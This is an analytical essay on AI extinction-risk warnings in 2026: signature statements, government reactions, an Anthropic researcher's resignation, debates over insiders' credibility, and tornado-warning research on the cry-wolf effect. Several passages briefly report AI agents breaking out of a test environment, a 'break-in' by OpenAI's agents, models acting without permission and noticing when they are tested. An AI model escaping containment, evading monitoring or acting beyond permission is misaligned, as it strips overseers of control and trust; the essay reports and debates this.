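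Reports differ on how many people signed in Rome. Diaz-Maurin counted more than a dozen Nobel laureates, while Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, wrote that more than 30 had gathered for the ceremony. Interaksyon's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* (2026) put the total at more than 200 signers. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reported that about 200 people attended the meeting. They included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and laureates in peace and medicine, whose prizes don't make them authorities on AI.

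Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, warned at the launch that AI is "developing faster than humans can comprehend". Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called the declaration a useful starting point but said its practical value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules. The treaty is the easiest part to check, although governments could argue for years about which uses of AI are reckless.

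Less than two weeks later, AI workers issued their own statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signers from the leading companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned that they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to control its pace. The Decoder pointed out that they asked for the ability to slow down, but not for a pause.

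This demand is much weaker than the 2023 letter's, but it came from the people that letter had asked to stop. Altman had also begun to say that AI companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI had already paused its own model training for a time because of the July break-in, which it had not done in response to the 2023 letter, despite more than 30,000 signatures.

### What governments did with the sentence

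Politicians have quoted the 2023 sentence in major speeches. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read it word for word in her State of the Union address that September. She then proposed a global framework for AI and an expert body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate science for governments. The Commission had already proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021, so the law can't have come from the sentence.

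Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, reacted sooner, sharing the sentence on Twitter and writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Sunak (2023) quoted the sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. He announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and he too wanted an expert panel inspired by the IPCC.

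Sunak took the warning seriously because, he said, leaders have a responsibility to do so when so many of the biggest developers warn of these risks. For him, the signers' identity made up for some of what the text left out. But the statement doesn't fully explain the institute or the summit, because Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of AI companies a few days before it came out. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley refers to "catastrophic" harm and doesn't mention extinction.

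Neither leader treated the sentence as a reason to slow AI down. Von der Leyen announced that AI start-ups would get access to Europe's supercomputers. Sunak promised almost £1 billion for a new supercomputer, said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and told people not to lose sleep over the risk. Because the sentence proposes no remedy, politicians could quote it in support of plans they already had without contradicting it. Some signers would have welcomed those plans, and others would have thought them reckless.

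The sentence's clearest link to the US Congress is that Representative Ted Lieu signed it. Altman's best-known Senate testimony, on 16 May 2023, can't have been a response to the sentence because it came two weeks earlier. Three signers, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Amodei, testified before the same subcommittee in July, but senators would probably have wanted to hear from them anyway. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, much as the 2025 statement had, but Axios reported his proposal as part of the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation.

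China's case shows only that a similar warning came after the joint statements. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). 青原 wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

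But 青原 cites President Xi Jinping and the World Bank, not any scientists' statement, and doesn't call for a slowdown. The scientists' warnings may have reached the Party's press through Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher who had signed the 2023 sentence. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, published a conversation with him about superintelligence (彭 and 曾 (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). This shows that China's official media published a signer's views, but not that he influenced the essay.

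In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, and the Chinese version of the announcement just says "AI". The name is therefore weak evidence that the talks drew on the 2025 statement. Trump has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), which makes it less likely that a statement about extinction persuaded him.

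In November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Rome signers had asked for something similar four months earlier. But Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The critics and the signers' replies

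Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers it cited. Its first reference is a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days of the letter's release, they objected that people and companies were already causing harm with AI, and that talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from this. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated content, but thought fearmongering overshadowed them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, responded similarly to the extinction sentence. He pointed to systems in policing, courts and job interviews that had proved inaccurate and prejudiced.

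Hendrycks anticipated this criticism in the press release for the one-sentence statement, writing that society should deal with immediate harms such as misinformation and also confront the risk to human existence. The pause letter had also raised propaganda and job losses, and asked for laws to make companies liable for harm. So the signers can fairly say that they never asked anyone to ignore present harms. Talk of extinction could still make people care less about those harms, and psychologists have tested this in experiments.

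Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit Ng's theory.

Hinton's reply defends Hinton well, but it doesn't cover Altman, who had asked the Senate in May to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Large companies can afford to follow such a rule more easily than small ones. Meta's absence from the list also fits Ng's theory, since Meta was then giving away its models. But a company head can be sincerely afraid and also see an advantage in regulation. The theory fits the pause letter poorly, because a pause would have held back the leaders while their rivals caught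 up. By November 2026 the Center for AI Safety was organizing a statement against Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the center's sentence on extinction risk.

Other critics thought the evidence was too weak. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign. He argued that it was premature to discuss making superhuman AI safe before anyone had a basic design for an AI as clever as a dog. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the pause letter misleading because it focused on speculative dangers and neglected ones that people could already study, such as users relying on inaccurate tools. They later argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, similarly warned in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM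 Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation is "a very inexact process".

Hendrycks had also answered this, saying that pandemics weren't on the public's mind before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. His argument is persuasive for modest precautions such as testing models, but a ban would need better evidence.

Some of that evidence has since emerged. In 2023, Sharkey said there was no evidence of an existential threat, and LeCun treated the problem as one for the distant future. By 2026, AI agents had broken out of a test environment on their own, and more than 1,300 people in the industry thought the industry could be close to automating AI research. Both developments make it harder to argue that the discussion is premature, though neither shows that AI will cause extinction.

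## Should warnings from inside AI companies be believed more or less?

People who work at AI companies use models that the public hasn't seen, and they usually learn first when one misbehaves. Their careers, and often the value of their shares, also depend on the technology. People who heard the insider warnings of September 2026 disagreed about whether the insiders' knowledge or their stake in the technology mattered more.

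### Three days in September

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of text. In his posts of 8 September, he criticized both his employers. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026) reports both remarks in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

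His most quoted claim was that his colleagues, the people building AI, believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers try to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the researchers were under, though he didn't call it fake.

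Evan Hubinger, who still led a safety team at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger thought the company was doing what it could, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The writer Cal Newport found such replies more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he pointed out that former employees had made similar claims before, but the people now making them still worked at the company.

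Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also supported the warning. He saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Axios reported that he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on Wednesday, 9 September.

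On Thursday Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the warning at a defence conference in Washington. He said people could easily fall into a "doom loop" and that all their fears about data centres and change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market and cooperation between industry and government could limit the harm, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

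### Why this resignation spread

Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 150 million views within three days, roughly 25 times Leike's total.

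Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was more willing to listen. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, few people had complaints about the AI industry. By September 2026, most Americans opposed new data centres, and many were worried about their electricity bills. Forlini (2026) adds in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong. Support from Hubinger and Marks also drew more attention to the story.

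Some of the spread may have been luck. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it to others. This process can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

These explanations have different implications for whether people should believe Coxon. The break-in was evidence about how AI behaves, so it was a relevant reason to take him more seriously. The price of electricity is not evidence about the chance of extinction. If a cascade produced much of the attention, Coxon's 150 million views are no reason to trust him more than Leike or Sharma.

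### A warning that also sells the product

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the warnings help to sell AI, though he doesn't claim that they are insincere. His reasoning is that investors and customers want powerful technology, and nothing could be more powerful than something that might end the human race. He writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

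We can test this objection by asking whether each speaker would have done the same thing without believing in the danger. In its prospectus for the share sale, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies have to disclose risks before going public. A careful lawyer might have included that warning even if nobody at the company was afraid, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe.

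Hubinger's post is harder to explain as promotion, because it said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling the most dangerous kind of AI. Someone who only wanted to promote the company would probably say that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic knows how to control it. Axios compared the post to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The post may have attracted some investors, but it also gave politicians a reason to restrict the company's work.

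Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". If he is right, a sincere warning sells AI as well as an insincere one, so we can't infer the speaker's motives from the fact that it sells. But his argument does suggest that the public hears a skewed sample of warnings. A drug company has a strong reason to silence an employee who says its product is deadly. An AI company may have less reason to do so if the claim also makes its product sound impressive. More warnings would then reach the public from AI companies than from an equally worried industry of another kind.

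The science writer Philip Ball objects to the authority people give insiders. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls it odd that a junior researcher who said nothing new set off a panic, and complains that few journalists asked where his claims came from. Ball thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that the public has learned to defer to them.

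Coxon's rank is a weak reason to dismiss the warning because, as Ball acknowledges, Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". The warning was old, though, so people who had already heard it from Hinton had less to learn from Coxon. Ball's point about authority is stronger, because estimating the chance of extinction requires knowing both how language models are trained and how governments, armies or markets would respond to a dangerous one. Someone can know a lot about the first and very little about the second.

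### What Coxon gave up

Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before they owned any of their shares, and Coxon left after about four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had stayed, he would have received his first shares in early November, less than two weeks before they began trading.

Someone who didn't believe the warning and wanted money would have stayed until November. Someone who wanted fame might have left, but Coxon had little reason to expect this much attention, since Sharma's similar resignation had attracted less than a hundredth as many views. His departure is therefore close to a costly signal of sincerity. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had left after years of work, presumably once they owned their shares.

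Nobody has said how much the shares Coxon gave up would have been worth. He also still has equity in OpenAI, which may have made it easier to give up the other shares. If Serazio is right that talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies, Coxon could profit from his own warning, though he could lose money if governments respond by halting AI development.

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up nothing comparable. They risked annoying their employer, but perhaps only slightly, since Anthropic's chief executive has often warned about AI himself.

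### Access and agreement

Insiders' warnings deserve extra weight if they are based on things outsiders can't see. Coxon told Axios that AI models "know when they're being tested", which he called a daily fact of working with them. If so, a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well afterwards. He also thought the models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved.

But Coxon made little use of his access. Forlini complained that he gave no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a danger. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, said Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about the practices that worried him. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to later. That is honest, but it means his argument rests more on his judgement about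 the future than on anything he witnessed. Forlini also said Coxon didn't tell the public what to do, which is a little unfair, because Coxon did argue that a temporary ban on improving AI models might eventually be necessary.

Other former employees may have seen more than they reported. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic used concealed clauses in severance agreements to stop people from criticizing it, and backed off only after critics attacked OpenAI for a similar practice. If the post is right, the silence of people who signed those agreements is weak evidence that they had nothing to report.

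Agreement between rival companies is harder to dismiss. Coxon had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky. People from rival companies also signed the July statement on the pace of AI. These companies compete for customers and staff, and some of their employees deeply distrust one another, so they are unlikely to have coordinated their warnings.

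Insiders who give warnings could still share a mistake. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and most of its early staff came from the community of people already worried about AI safety. In 2016, Christiano had written an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Many of these people feared advanced AI before any of today's models existed, so they might have given the same warnings in 2026 whatever they had seen at work.

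This also offers another explanation for Marks's remark that senior employees worry more. Marks gave no figures, and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto gave none for its similar claim about the bomb. Senior people may worry more because they know more, or because they joined earlier, when Anthropic was hiring mostly worried people. An anonymous survey of when employees joined and how their views have changed could help separate the two explanations.

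According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. That makes his post more useful than a simple endorsement, because a change of mind is more informative than a view held for a decade.

Sceptics have interests too. Michael was leading the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster. He had also helped lead its failed negotiations with Anthropic, which wanted extra safeguards on military use of its models. The Pentagon then declared the company a threat to the American supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Michael would have had reasons to play down Coxon's warning even if he had thought it right, so his rejection of it is weak evidence that the danger is small.

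### Words and conduct

Marks gave two reasons why the people who run AI companies would keep building the technology even if they really fear extinction: commercial incentives, and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build it first.

An executive might think the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless rival wins the race and 15 per cent if her own company does. She could be terrified and still keep building AI. An executive who saw no danger would also keep building it, so a company's continued work on AI is only weak evidence of which view its executive holds.

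Support for binding rules would be more revealing. If competition is what keeps companies from slowing down, an executive who is truly afraid should welcome laws that slow every company, including her own. The record is mixed. Amodei signed the July statement, and both companies paused some training while they investigated the incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But on 28 August, less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

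In *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI newsletter Transformer, asks why Amodei makes such "timid" policy proposals if he sees extreme danger ahead. Hashim fears that this makes it easy to dismiss Amodei as another chief executive "crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor", and that dismissing him could be a fatal mistake if the warnings are right.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a pledge to stop building AI tools if they outstripped the company's ability to control them (AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*). In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. One defense is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a rival, but that was just as true when Anthropic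 made the promise. A pledge that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep is fairly weak evidence that the company believes its own warnings.

The gap between the company's words and its conduct is a good reason to give less weight to its own warnings, but not to dismiss Coxon, who resigned because of that gap. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

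### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before, the Center for AI Safety had released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signers gave three main reasons. Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but is racing to build it first. It uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. And it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

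*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center made a slightly different accusation in its announcement, that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Of all these charges, this would be the most damaging if true, because a company that fears a race has an excuse for building dangerous AI but much less of one for opposing rules that would also bind its rivals.

Asked about the wider criticism that month, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially. That explains why a safety company might want to lead the industry. Whether the strategy is working depends on whether Anthropic's rivals copy its precautions or only speed up to keep pace with it, in which case the critics have a point.

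*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. They included Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who doubts most predictions of doom. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, the center's director.

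People who disagree about the danger could all sign the statement because it reports Anthropic's warning without endorsing it. Someone who thinks self-improving AI will kill everyone can sign because Anthropic is building it, and someone who thinks the danger is a fantasy can sign because they believe Anthropic is using that fantasy to gain power. Because signers can disagree this much, the number of signatures isn't evidence of how likely extinction is.

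The mix of signers lends some weight to the one conclusion they share, that people shouldn't rely on Anthropic's reputation for safety, because no single side's bias could explain why they all signed. But a few of them run their own technology companies and might benefit if Anthropic lost standing. Readers can check the specific charges without relying on the signers, because pledges and lobbying leave records.

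The statement also weakens the theory that talk of extinction is merely Anthropic's marketing. Some of the people most afraid of AI want nothing to do with the company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

### What insiders can and can't know

Insiders' claims deserve different weight depending on what kind of claim they are making. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, suggests asking whether a researcher is reporting an experiment, extrapolating a trend or expressing a personal probability. Much of the argument in September instead accepted or rejected the insiders' claims as a whole.

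| Claim | Kind of claim | What an insider's word adds |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues fear that AI could kill everyone | Report of what others believe | A lot, though insiders may mix mainly with people who agree |
| Models notice when someone is testing them | Observation | A lot, and outside testers can check it |
| AI agents broke out of test environments | Observation | Little, because the companies have admitted it |
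| Nobody can yet reliably align superintelligence | Expert assessment | A fair amount, since a hidden solution would probably be inside a company |
| The chance of extinction within ten years is above 10% | Personal probability | Little beyond what other well-informed people could say |

Coxon's most famous sentence belongs in the first row because he was reporting what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger and Marks, who were well placed to know, confirmed it. There is also some public evidence. By late July, 533 Anthropic employees had signed the statement on pacing AI, about a tenth of the more than 5,000 staff Nolan reported in November. That shows widespread concern about speed, although signers did not have to believe that AI might cause extinction.

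Many people instead heard a prediction that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Davila Montenegro, a physicist, points out that this requires several further steps. Dangerous abilities would have to appear by then, someone would have to deploy them, and the AI would have to defeat every safeguard and kill everybody. A researcher in a lab may be very well placed to judge whether the abilities will appear, but she has no special insight into whether AI would go on to kill everybody.

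Hubinger's 10 per cent depends on all of these steps. Nolan noted that it was close to the results of a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose typical answer was 5 per cent for extinction or something as severe, and 10 per cent when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only the next ten years, a limit the survey questions did not set. Still, the similarity suggests that he may have based it more on public arguments than on confidential information from inside Anthropic.

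The next decade will not do much to test his figure either. People have a 90 per cent chance of surviving to 2036 if the true risk is 10 per cent and a 99 per cent chance if it is 1 per cent, so survival would be only 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate.

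## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

If humanity is still here in 2036, many people will probably remember the insider warnings of 2026, fairly or not, as false alarms. That could make them less likely to respond to the next warning, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Researchers have looked for this effect for more than forty years, and their results are less clear than Aesop's fable suggests.

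The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory for his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them with a shock again. The second threat produced weaker signs of fear, such as a raised heart rate. This doesn't establish whether people would ignore a real warning, because someone who is less afraid may still take shelter.

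### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings offer the best natural test because American forecasters issue so many, and about three in four are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, also varies from place to place, so researchers can compare areas with more and fewer false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties in areas with different false-alarm ratios from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a fairly typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. At that rate, a tornado that would otherwise have killed ten people would kill about 11 to 13.

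These figures don't show what anyone did when the warning came. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer by telephoning 804 people within a month of one of 17 storms or warnings. For every extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that someone had taken protective action were about 2 per cent lower. The effect on sheltering was larger. If as many people sheltered as did nothing in one county, then in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher, about 38 people would shelter for every 62 who did nothing.

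Yet the people surveyed by phone had little idea how common false alarms were. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. Their ratings also didn't predict whether they had acted. People seem unlikely to lose faith in warnings because of false alarms they haven't noticed. They may get into the habit of waiting without keeping count, or counties with more false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter. The response rate was only 11 per cent, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

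A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. On average, people guessed that 39 per cent of local warnings were false, when the true figure was about 87 per cent. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

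The studies may conflict less than they seem to. About 30 per cent of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, and few lived anywhere with reliable warnings. Their survey therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a good warning system gets worse.

False alarms may lead to inaction by reducing trust. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) compared survey answers with the National Weather Service's records of warnings and storms. An earlier conference paper by Ripberger and colleagues (2013) describes an online survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. People's experience of errors partly explained how accurate they thought the warnings were. Those who thought the warnings less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely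 to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did, but the pattern fits the findings on deaths.

Some people who seem to ignore warnings have no safe way to act on them. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in 2017. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The survivors had followed the threat closely as it developed, but many had nowhere safe to go. Anyone who counted only how many people sheltered would have mistaken this lack of options for complacency.

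### Salting the roads

Unlike comparisons between counties, experiments can show whether false alarms make people stop listening, because researchers decide who gets them. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a road-salting company over 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 per cent. The experimenters varied how readily a computer aid recommended salting. Some students also saw the probability of a freeze.

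| Aid recommends salt if chance of freeze is at least | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students were less likely to follow the most cautious aid, which gave nine more false alarms than the aid with a 20 per cent threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent removed another 11 false alarms but made no significant difference to compliance. A compliance score of 1 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who never saw it. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that LeClerc and Joslyn knew of no earlier controlled experiment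 that had found a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though the effect they found was moderate.

Showing students the probability of a freeze helped more than reducing false alarms. Those who saw it followed the advice more closely and made better decisions, probably because a night without a freeze doesn't contradict a forecast of a 25 per cent chance. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which describes a similar game, found that firm recommendations are more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they convey false certainty.

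Students playing for a few dollars may behave differently from families deciding whether to leave home. But *Weathering Climate Change* reports a similar result from an experiment with farmers, whose income depends on the weather. Farmers who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds of the game and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

### How large an effect matters?

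Together, these studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect is real but usually modest. People don't stop listening after one or two false alarms, and many keep responding to warnings that are usually wrong. Some of the decline in response is reasonable. Someone who thought half of all warnings were right, then learns that only a quarter are, should be half as worried by the next one.

But even a modest effect can change how readily experts should warn. In the earlier example of 10,000 imaginary years, experts guarding against a loss 1,000 times the cost of acting did best by warning on slight evidence if people acted on every alarm. If the extra false alarms led people to ignore just 6 per cent of warnings, the experts would do better to wait for fair evidence. A larger possible loss makes it more tempting to warn early, but it also increases the harm done when people ignore a correct warning.

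### Do misses cost more trust?

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more storms. After a survey found that frequent sirens had made many people complacent, the National Weather Service put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Between 2011 and 2015 the share of its tornado warnings that were false fell from 73 to 70 per cent, while the share of tornadoes it detected fell from 75 to 58 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Many of the missed tornadoes were weak, but the detection rate still fell much more than the false alarm rate.

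Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested the effects of false alarms and missed alarms separately. They gave people in the United Kingdom an imaginary budget for each of ten seasons and asked how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, one group got forecasts in which more than half of the warnings were false, and another got forecasts in which more than half of the reassuring messages were followed by extreme weather. A third group got accurate probabilities. In the tenth season, all three groups got accurate forecasts.

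People who had experienced many false alarms paid less for protection after a warning, which fits the fable. Those who had experienced many misses understandably paid more when there was no warning, but also paid more when there was one. The misses seem to have made them more cautious in general. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the stated probability, so people who had seen many errors still took the forecast into account.

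This suggests that misses reduce people's willingness to act on a warning less than false alarms do, but it doesn't show that people forgive misses. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, the aid with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of 18 freezes, and students' decisions matched its advice no more often than if they had never seen it. That was sensible, since its advice was often not to salt when they should have. Ripberger and colleagues treat both kinds of error as threats to trust, and nobody has clearly shown which is worse.

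Early errors may do lasting damage to trust. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people who first received poor forecasts still trusted the forecasts less after they improved.

### Forgiving a near-miss

People seem to care about why an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about a storm that changed or weakened. Another 35 per cent described a warning given without good reason, and one person said of the forecasters, "they lied to us". If a funnel cloud passes overhead without touching down, the first group would probably call the warning a near-miss, while the second might call it a mistake.

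There is some evidence that people forgive near-misses. People in the southeastern survey said they mostly felt relieved and grateful after a false alarm, and they were no angrier than during the warning. About 58 per cent agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44 per cent agreed that they became more critical of those warnings. A siren that goes off because of a fault is harder to forgive. People in Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam, might not have time to wait if it failed, but one resident told Nautilus that after so many false alarms she would wait to find out whether the next one was real.

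Officials can't count on an explanation to restore trust, though. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends openness to reduce scepticism. But *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found little evidence that explaining how forecasters reach their recommendations works as well as giving people the probabilities. In Trainor's study, people's definitions of a false alarm made no clear difference to whether they took action.

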